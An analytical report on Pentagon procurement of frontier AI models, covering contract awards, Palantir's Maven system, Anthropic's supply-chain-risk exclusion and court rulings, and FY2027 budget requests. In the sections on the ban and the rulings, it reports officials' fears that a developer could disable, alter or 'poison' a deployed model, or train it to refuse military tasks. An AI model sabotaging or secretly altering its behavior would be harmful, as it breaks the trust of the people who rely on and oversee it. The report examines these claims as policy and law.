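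The Pentagon and OpenAI had by then greatly expanded what OpenAI was to deliver, so the entry may be incomplete. The Pentagon could have put money for classified work in another agreement or in an unpublished record. But nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI has received anything close to $200 million.

In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, obligated the full $3.5 million of a one-year agreement with OpenAI, more than was committed under the better-known agreement. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* describes its purpose only as "AI platform training". Jack Poulson, an independent journalist who reported on the deal, blames its obscurity partly on the disclosure exemption for "other transaction agreements". It is hard to know how many more agreements of this size exist.

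Even a contract with little money obligated can matter to the office that manages it. Soon after OpenAI's award, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the CDAO had important posts vacant and that there were rumors it might be cut or merged with other Pentagon innovation offices. The publication noted that running the contract helped the office's chances but hardly guaranteed its survival. The CDAO benefited from having the project at all, so the $200 million announcement helped whether or not the money was ever obligated.

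The awards also put the companies in a better position to sell more. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. A successful prototype could lead to a production agreement.

Less is documented about work for intelligence agencies. Anthropic changed its usage policy in 2024 to allow foreign intelligence analysis, and its partnership with Palantir and Amazon served both intelligence and defense agencies, but the companies did not publish the amounts. According to SiliconANGLE, Altman said that intelligence agencies' use of OpenAI's models would require a "follow-on modification" to the Pentagon contract. A modification is a much smaller step than a new award because it adds to an existing agreement.

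### The classified agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Oracle soon became the eighth. The networks are at what the Pentagon calls Impact Level 6, which covers information classified up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, which officials use for more sensitive systems.

The eight companies sell different things. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, supply frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the secure clouds in which models run, although they also build models, according to TechSpot. Nvidia, best known for chips, offers its open Nemotron models, and Reflection AI, a startup that Nvidia backs, is developing other open models. Customers can inspect, modify and run open models without the developer's help, so using them would make the Pentagon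 much less dependent on any company's continued goodwill.

Reflection had not released a model when it got its agreement. In a letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked how the Pentagon had chosen the company and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. The letter does not establish that anyone did. The Pentagon may also have had an innocent reason for its choice. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has made American open models a priority, and few companies make them.

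Not all of the eight agreements in the announcement were new. OpenAI said that its agreement was the one it had already announced around the beginning of March, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified networks for years, and it was unclear how much the new agreements changed for them. Michael told CNBC that relying on one company would have been irresponsible, and that the Pentagon had looked for several suppliers after learning that one partner (clearly Anthropic) did not want to work on the Pentagon's terms.

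The Pentagon did not immediately answer when Noury, a reporter for Military Times, asked about the financial terms. Two months later, Senator Warren complained that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She asked for the full text of all eight and whether their terms were identical. The terms may differ. A person familiar with one company's agreement told reporters that it called for respect for constitutional rights and for human oversight of missions in which an AI system acts fully or partly autonomously.

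These agreements make an interest group hard to measure because companies would announce very different kinds in much the same words. An agreement could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or it could be a permission to operate on certain networks that brings in no money until some office places an order.

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French AI developer, that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models and services. The ministry's AI agency manages the agreement, and the models run on French-controlled infrastructure. The agreement sets the terms for later orders but, like a contract ceiling, does not show how much the ministry will buy.

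The French government wants to avoid depending on American technology, which leaves it with few suppliers. The Pentagon can replace one American developer with another, but the French ministry would have trouble replacing Mistral with a French company that has comparable models. Even a modest contract could therefore give Mistral considerable political influence. Mistral also has more reason than a large American company to value the state as a customer, because it has less money from other sources.

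### What the contract papers contain

Nearly everything the public knows about the terms of the 2025 awards comes from a lawsuit. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on them on September 8, 2026. The pages include the original agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments, and many are heavily redacted. According to The Intercept, the group has posted them on its website.

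All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would improve "military advantage", military usefulness or decision-making. The uses range from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. The papers also mention refining frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". The unredacted text does not define "autonomous systems", which could mean armed drones, cargo vehicles or programs that process invoices.

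Under an "information sharing" provision, the Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions, the threats it faces and its plans for adopting AI. It may also give them benchmark datasets, which are collections of test problems with known answers. For example, the Pentagon could assemble 500 old intelligence questions that analysts eventually resolved, and a developer could test whether its model would have answered them correctly. A developer can't easily get such a test elsewhere, and if the rules allow, it could use the results to improve its next model.

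The companies in turn give the Pentagon information. They comment on its AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and on "projections of future trends in frontier AI maturation". They hold seminars for military staff and take part in tabletop exercises, in which officials and experts talk through an imagined crisis step by step. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics, in classified settings where necessary, and to lead seminars on responsible AI.

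These briefings are a likely channel for the influence Eisenhower feared from a scientific-technological elite. If an official bases a five-year plan on the companies' forecast of what models will do in year three, the program will depend on that forecast coming true, even if the advice was honest.

The contracts also require the companies to forecast risks, on the grounds that they can see clearly what is coming and help the Pentagon avoid surprise. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, calls this a conflict of interest. She says the companies have offered little evidence for their forecasts and have emphasized risks that suit them, such as an arms race, and she would prefer independent assessments. Her objection is strong when a forecast leads to a purchase. But outsiders often lack access to unreleased models, so an official who refused to listen to the developers would plan with worse information.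 An official could reasonably take their briefings and pay someone else to check them.

An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated February 27, 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help government employees install and use OpenAI's system. They may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, so an OpenAI engineer could work in the headquarters directing a war. They may also go to "theatre components", the parts of the armed services assigned to those commands.

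Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that the papers appear to be the first to describe this collaboration explicitly. In her view, engineers are working in lockstep with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing, which casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The papers support her claim of close collaboration, but they are weaker evidence that the work extends to killing, because they describe general areas of use and the government has redacted most of the details that would settle the question.

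Engineers of this kind are normal in business software, where a supplier's staff often spend months at a large customer's office. They fix faults, but they also learn what the customer wants next and can propose it before anyone else does.

The redactions cover some of the most important terms. As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to its purchase list, and the government withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, where one would be most likely to appear.

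### The integrator: Palantir and Maven

An integrator combines other companies' products into a system that a customer can use. Palantir does this in the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video program that Google left in 2019. The system brings together satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces. Officers use it to follow events on a map, find possible targets and pass them to the units that might attack them.

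Maven existed before it included a frontier model, and most of its parts are not language models. Palantir has not published Maven's full design, but a system of this type answers a question roughly as follows. Suppose an officer wants to know which fuel depots near a port have had unusual truck traffic this week.

1. Maven checks what the officer has permission to see and searches the data for relevant images and reports.
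2. It sends the results, the question and some standing instructions to a language model in a secure data center.
3. The model writes a summary or asks for another search, which Maven then runs.
4. Maven puts the answer on the map, with links to the reports, and keeps a record of what the officer did.

Only the third step uses the developer's model. To switch to a different model, engineers have to connect it, rewrite instructions that suited the old one, test the results and get security approval. None of this is trivial, and the new model may be worse. But the officer's screen, data and training stay the same, and so does Palantir's contract.

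The CDAO has bought models in this way as well as directly. In its July 2025 announcement of the four awards, it said it was providing AI models inside several of its existing data platforms, including Maven. The models were one component among many in those platforms, and the CDAO did not say which companies had developed them.

Palantir's contract is also larger and longer than the developers'. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded it a five-year contract for Maven with a ceiling of $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion. That is more than six times the ceiling of each of the four CDAO awards. These figures too are limits, not revenue. But much of the Pentagon's AI procurement money has gone to Palantir and Anduril, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. Its report *The Business of Military AI* adds that both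 companies' share of defense revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable contractors.

An integrator also stands between the developer and the people who use its model. The Intercept, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools were involved in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. Secrecy may explain his lack of knowledge just as well as the integrator's role does.

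The developer can still have a strong position for a time. Mowshowitz wrote in early 2026 that Claude was the only large language model successfully deployed on classified networks, and TechSpot describes it as one of the few. While that lasted, Palantir had to take what Anthropic supplied or do without. Each additional model the Pentagon approves for those networks weakens the developer's position and strengthens the integrator's, and in May 2026 the Pentagon cleared the way for several at once.

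If Congress canceled Maven, Palantir's employees, the officials who manage the program and the officers who use it every day would lose the most. Their losses would be about the same whichever developer's model Maven used.

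## Who depends on whom: defense revenue and the exclusion of Anthropic

A company depends on the Pentagon if it would lose much of its income if the Pentagon stopped buying. The military depends on a company's model if replacing it would take a long time or make the military noticeably worse at its work. Either kind of dependence can exist without the other. An army may rely on one factory for a radio part that earns the owner almost nothing. A caterer who feeds three bases could go bankrupt without them, but the bases would find a replacement within weeks.

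In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, whose model it had relied on for classified work. The episode is the best evidence so far of how much the Pentagon and frontier AI developers depend on each other.

### A small contract and a large threat

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon ran for two years with a ceiling of $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent every dollar, Anthropic would have received an average of $100 million a year.

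How much that mattered depends on the company's total revenue. Anthropic told a federal court that the government's measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they took full effect, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic must therefore have expected at least $2 billion in revenue that year, which would make the contract's $100 million at most 5 percent of the total. The true share was probably far smaller, because the contract set a maximum rather than a guaranteed payment and Anthropic had many customers it did not expect to lose. If its revenue were $10 billion, $100 million would be 1 percent, and if it were $50 billion, 0.2 percent.

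OpenAI's agreement has the same ceiling, but the Pentagon had obligated only about 1 percent of it after nine months. A company that needed government money would also be unlikely to waive its license fees for government employees.

Lockheed Martin depends far more on government sales than frontier AI developers do, because it makes fighters and missiles that only governments buy. A developer with a $100 million Pentagon contract would get half its revenue from the Pentagon only if its total revenue were $200 million, which would cover little of the cost of training frontier models.

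Anthropic feared losing at least twenty times what its Pentagon contract could pay in a year, because the Pentagon's other suppliers are also Anthropic's customers. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, may pay for Claude to help its programmers, lawyers and sales writers. If the Pentagon makes it choose between Claude and its defense contracts, it will choose the contracts. Anthropic estimated that it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon.

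A company in a lawsuit has an incentive to overstate its losses, but the government gave the California court no evidence against this estimate. A different court was less convinced in April, writing that the extent of the financial harm was "not fully clear", as PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported. Even if Anthropic's estimate was several times too high, the Pentagon had much more power over the company through other companies' purchases than through its own.

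### From the ultimatum to the ban

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy was looser than the public one and permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

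In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon demanded an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

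On February 24, 2026, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon bar its products. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defense requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

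These threats don't fit together well. The first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second as too important to do without.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both men gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch.

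The formal justification came afterward. On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Hegseth made the designations the next day, under two statutes. On March 4, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's notices, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the appeals court that it did not receive the full determination until March 19.

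On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to extend the ban to contractors. Civilian agencies had already begun to stop using Claude. The Treasury and the State Department cut it off within days, and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude.

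### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress assigned challenges under the two statutes to different courts. The statutes also define a supply-chain risk differently, which largely explains why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
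| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. No one in the government's record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's statement, and in his memorandum Michael cited the company's behavior in the press.

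Lin also found little support for the security argument. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The government eventually stopped relying on the risk that it would do so and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence undersecretary, but Michael had written it while negotiating with the company. No statute let Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. But Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

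At the appeals court's hearing in May, two of the three judges worried that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Rao later joined Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Trump nominated Rao and Katsas to the court, and George H. W. Bush nominated Henderson.

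Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse something the military considered necessary. He held that such training "manipulates" the product within the meaning of the second statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought that intentions did not matter under this statute. The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

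The majority disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon had acted. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority attributed the action to the refused contract term and saw no connection to Anthropic's public advocacy, which the Pentagon had tolerated for years. The majority also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin thought the continued negotiations showed that the Pentagon did not really consider the company a danger, while Katsas thought they showed that the Pentagon bore no grudge. Both may be partly right, since Michael seems to have wanted a deal even while his superiors wanted to punish the company as a warning to others.

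Henderson objected to the majority's reading of "manipulate". The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute, so she thought it should mean something similarly deceptive or subversive. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review give the example of a software company that can cut off customers for not paying, which could count as a supply-chain risk because it can deny the government access. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe other kinds of threats.

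The case for the Pentagon rests on a commander's reasonable wish to know before a battle what his tools will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that an important supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful uses. This uncertainty is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy its models elsewhere, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from using Claude. Still, a contractor who writes military software with Claude does bring some of the same uncertainty into the product.

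The wider ban is no longer in effect, and Mondaq explains that the remaining order covers only the use of Anthropic's products in work on Pentagon contracts, and only once a contracting officer has applied it. A company may be unable to use Claude for the software in a missile but can probably still use it to write advertisements for its civilian helicopters. Other federal agencies may also use Claude. Some contractors may still drop it entirely, because it is a nuisance to separate the two kinds of work and prove to the government that they are separate.

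On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing.

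### Replacing Claude on classified networks

The 180 days ended on September 1. On September 10 Michael told reporters "about 90%" of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other companies' models, and he expected to finish the move by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Palantir's part of the work, including the Maven Smart System, had moved months earlier. Michael said officers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

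Michael is not a neutral witness, because he negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum against it before reporting that replacing it had "been great". He did not say whether the 90 percent referred to programs, users or computing time, and the remaining 10 percent could be the hardest part. But Maven was one of the most important systems that used Claude, and if officers had lost it or found it badly damaged during a war, somebody would probably have told a reporter.

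The move was probably feasible because the military already had to replace its models regularly. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, so when Anthropic offers a better one, the customer replaces the entire model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new version before they approve it. They can test a competitor's model in much the same way, and engineers don't have to rebuild a system like Maven to use it.

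The military therefore did depend on Claude technically, since even an angry president gave the Pentagon six months to stop using it, but the dependence was not very deep. By contrast, an air force that fell out with the maker of its main fighter would need many years to replace the aircraft, and would have to keep buying spare parts from that company in the meantime.

The government had more trouble giving up Anthropic's newest model. On April 7 the company announced a project to use the model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei discussed working together on the project with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had just declared Anthropic a risk to its systems. Government lawyers gave Lin no evidence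 to explain why officials would want such a company's help. The simplest explanation is that some officials thought no other model was as good for this work.

Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. He said the lead in AI changes every month, perhaps every week, so a military with a single supplier might end up with a model that had fallen behind. His "number one idea" was to get several suppliers. The agreements with eight companies in May fit this policy, as do the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil.

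The policy requires the Pentagon to test, approve and connect several models when one might be enough. But it prevents any single company from holding up an operation, and it lets the Pentagon compare prices and performance. It also makes threats like Hegseth's more credible. He told Amodei in February that he had other vendors, but some of them still had to get their models onto classified networks. By September they had largely done so, and the next developer to object to a use will be much easier to replace.

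The effect on the companies' political influence is harder to predict. When the Pentagon buys from several suppliers, each one has less to lose from a cut and less power to resist it. But more companies then have a stake in the Pentagon's AI spending, and they can defend that spending together through a trade association.

### What the work gives besides money

If defense contracts bring in so little of a developer's revenue, its managers may want them for other reasons.

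One benefit of defense work is credibility. Anthropic went through an 18-month vetting process to get the clearance it needed for classified projects, and the government certified Claude for its more sensitive unclassified work. This could reassure a bank or hospital that worries about its data. The Pentagon can also take this benefit away. After the designation, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about their association with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defense.

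Most of the evidence on how customers reacted comes from Anthropic and describes the weeks before Lin blocked the government's measures. According to the National Law Review, the majority in the D.C. Circuit was skeptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation because the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since its exclusion. Investors evidently did not expect the Pentagon's ban to ruin Anthropic. They may have expected the ban to end, or thought that businesses elsewhere would buy whatever defense contractors did not. But a valuation is an estimate of what a company will earn over many years, so it doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic lost or gained in 2026.

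A second reason is access to officials. Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's briefings and exercises with developers when the Pentagon canceled its contracts, but within weeks its chief executive was talking to the White House about Mythos, a model that officials wanted. For a frontier developer, a defense contract may be a convenient way to reach officials, but not the only one. A developer whose models are good but not at the frontier would need the contract more.

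The third possible benefit is political protection of the kind the AI Now Institute describes. In February 2026 Anthropic was highly important strategically. It had a top-secret clearance and a model in use on classified networks, and its government customers had praised the product. The President still called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and tried to cut it off from every agency and military contractor. Any protection that defense work gives a company apparently ends when the company refuses an important demand.

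Defense work may even have made Anthropic more vulnerable. The dispute began over a contract, and Michael's memorandum depended on the claim that the military already used Claude in its operations. A developer that had never sold to the Pentagon would have had no contract terms to refuse. It could still have lost customers if Hegseth had acted against it for another reason, but he would have found that action harder to explain.

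### Weak ties, or a replaceable supplier

One can read the episode as evidence that the ties between the military and the frontier developers are weak. In the middle of a war, the Pentagon removed its main supplier of classified AI from most of its systems in about six months over a contract dispute, and there is no sign that officers or program managers were able to stop it. By contrast, supporters of the B-1 bomber fought Carter's cancellation in Congress for almost eight months. A constituency that can't keep a product its members use every day would seem to have little chance against a halt.

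This reading is doubtful because few people inside the Pentagon lost anything they would fight to keep. Maven kept its budget, Palantir kept its contract, and the officers, whose careers did not depend on Claude, kept their map with a different model behind it. By contrast, when Obama ended production of the F-22, some factories lost orders that no other customer could replace. One would not expect a program office to defend one model against others that did the job.

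Most of those who objected were outside the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen briefs from non-parties supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included technology trade associations, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. The trade associations told the California court that their members faced broken contracts and would have to re-engineer products that contained Claude. They were defending predictable rules for suppliers more than Anthropic itself, and some of their members presumably compete with it. Serving officers could hardly file a brief against their own secretary, so we can infer little from their silence.

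The other reading is that the Pentagon could replace Anthropic but still needed frontier models. On this view, its demand for these models grew even as it removed one of them, and the remaining companies learned the consequences of refusing. The claim about demand has good support. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other frontier models rather than older software, and it signed up more companies. Hegseth had also considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. These actions suggest that the Pentagon badly wanted frontier models and did not care which company supplied them, except perhaps in the case of Mythos.

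The second half is less certain. The trade associations did say that their members feared similar treatment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone involved. The National Law Review adds that the D.C. Circuit may have turned a law about hostile or compromised suppliers into one that officials can use against American companies whose restrictions get in their way.

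But fear of being excluded like Anthropic does not explain every developer's agreement. xAI had accepted the clause before Hegseth's ultimatum, and OpenAI obtained stricter terms on surveillance just after the ban, so the Pentagon was still willing to accept some limits. Fear better explains the agreements signed in May, though several of those companies had worked with the military for years and had other reasons to sign.

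The exclusion also cost Anthropic less than it first seemed it would. Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military, and Anthropic assumed he could when it estimated a loss in the billions. The order that survived is much narrower. A developer as rich as Anthropic can evidently absorb the loss. A smaller one that gets most of its revenue from a few defense contractors probably couldn't, and its managers would have to consider that before writing any restriction into a contract.

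The second reading fits the evidence better, at least as far as demand goes. The developers depend little on the Pentagon's own money. The Pentagon depends little on any one developer, but it has come to depend on having some frontier model. Nobody in the dispute proposed that the military do without one, so the episode can't show how hard officers and program managers would have fought to keep the technology.

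## Budgets and programs

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced one frontier model with others, and nobody there proposed going without. For that need to become a political interest, someone in the government must have money for frontier AI every year and stand to lose it. The B-1 bomber had a yearly budget and an Air Force that wanted the plane. Budget requests for AI are huge, but Congress has approved little of the newest money requested, most of which would buy things other than frontier models.

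People often speak of a single military "AI budget", which mixes three kinds of purchase:

- Frontier model subscriptions, under which the military pays a developer or a reseller to use a model such as ChatGPT.
- Computing infrastructure, meaning data centers and the specialized chips inside them.
- Drones and other autonomous weapons, along with the operators, depots and control software they need.

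Frontier developers earn money directly only from subscriptions. They might benefit from new military data centers if their models run there, but a drone manufacturer may have no dealings with them.

### What the Pentagon asked for

In April 2026 the Trump administration requested $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon for fiscal year 2027, which began in October. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was 44 percent more than Congress had provided the year before. The administration wanted $1.1 trillion as discretionary money, which comes from the yearly appropriation acts, and the other $350 billion as mandatory money through a reconciliation bill. "Mandatory" means that the money would come from a law other than an appropriation act, not that Congress has to provide it.

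The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) explains how the Pentagon would spend the $350 billion. It sets aside $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy:

- $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, a plan to buy cheap drones in great numbers
- $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", mostly computing
- $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified
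- $500 million for projects under the Pentagon's AI strategy

The Congressional Research Service lists the same $53.6 billion under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office for drones and other autonomous weapons. Another $1.0 billion in discretionary money brought the group's request to $54.6 billion, more than 240 times the amount it had received the year before (about $225 million).

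Most of this money has little to do with AI. The Department of War would spend $16.9 billion on drones and other unmanned systems, $14.4 billion on defending more than 250 sites against enemy drones, and $13.5 billion on logistics, such as leased depots and thousands of shipping containers adapted to carry, launch or support equipment. Another $4.3 billion would go to training people and units. Only $4.5 billion, about 8 percent, is for "collaborative autonomy", the software that lets drones work together. This software doesn't have to contain a frontier model, and a drone that must work without a radio link usually can't depend on a model in a distant data center.

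The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for its main computing plan, the AI Arsenal. According to FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal*, officials want more highly secure data centers and eventually hope to centralize the armed forces' supercomputers. DefenseScoop reports that they plan to fill the new buildings with an "initial fleet" of AI supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train and run models.

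The $29.5 billion is almost certainly part of the $46.0 billion for Sovereign AI Infrastructure, because all of it is mandatory money and the Pentagon's overview of its mandatory request has no other entry that would fit. Adding the two figures together probably counts the same data centers twice. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports another part of the plan, a $4.2 billion procurement line that had received no money in either of the two previous years.

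The Department of War argues that each of its offices now buys GPU clusters as it needs them, which wastes money and leaves the clusters disconnected. It wants large government-owned data centers, some contractor-owned ones, regional ones near military headquarters, and small computers in containers that troops can take with them. It also wants a "strategic training core", which suggests it intends to train models as well as run them.

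The AI Arsenal request is about 37 times the combined ceilings of the 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But if Congress approved it, chipmakers, builders and electricity suppliers would be paid first. Google could gain as both a maker of AI chips and a model developer. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain mainly if the new computers led the military to use their models more.

### Why it matters that the money is one-time

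Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters in April that the department had requested mandatory funding for "things that were kind of a one-time plus up". He added that mandatory funding would give the Pentagon more flexibility about when to obligate the money.

One-time money makes more sense for a data center, which the government builds once, than for the chips inside, which become outdated within a few years, or for drones that soldiers lose by the hundred. The Pentagon calls Drone Dominance a multi-year investment. If it spent the $53.6 billion over five years, it would spend about $11 billion a year. That is still nearly fifty times the autonomous warfare group's previous budget, but a much smaller jump than spending the full amount in one year.

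A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but it is harder to build a program on the money it provides. In the 2025 reconciliation law, Congress provided about $152 billion for national defense, some of it for broad purposes, and did not write the usual report tying each sum to a budget line. An office funded this way has no regular annual amount that it can ask legislators to renew.

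The Senate Appropriations Committee made several of these objections in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee wrote that steady progress, including on drones, depends on predictable yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" won't achieve it. It pointed out that a continuing resolution, the usual stopgap, doesn't extend programs funded through reconciliation. It complained that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the 2025 money almost a year after Congress passed it.

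House appropriators called the administration's strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs their defense subcommittee, told Air Force officials in April to put their priorities either in the base budget or in an emergency request. The appropriators also had their own interest at stake, because the armed services committees write the defense provisions in reconciliation and the appropriators lose control over the money. Their arguments about delays and continuing resolutions are still sound.

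### What the committees did with the request

The armed services and appropriations committees of both houses examined the yearly part of the request. The table includes Golden Dome, the administration's planned national missile defense, for comparison.

| Program | Requested in yearly bill | Requested through reconciliation | House committees | Senate committees | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
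| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (drones) | $1.0 billion | $53.6 billion | $1.0 billion from each | Armed Services: $1.0 billion. Appropriations: an additional $3 billion | None yet |
| AI Arsenal (computing) | Nothing | $29.5 billion | Nothing | Armed Services: nothing. Appropriations: at most a part | None yet |
| Golden Dome (missile defense) | $0.4 billion | $17.5 billion | $0.4 billion from each | Armed Services: $0.4 billion. Appropriations: $9.4 billion | None yet |

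The House's $1.0 billion for the autonomous warfare group is the full amount the Pentagon requested for it in the yearly bill, although it looks like a 98 percent cut from the total request. The House committees neither rejected the other $53.6 billion nor moved any of it into their own bills, which left the group dependent on reconciliation for that money.

The Senate Armed Services Committee also proposed $1.0 billion. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's bill would limit the group's funds, and the Defense Secretary's travel money, until the Pentagon delivered reports that Congress had already required. Since the committee backed the full amount, it probably wanted the reports rather than a smaller program.

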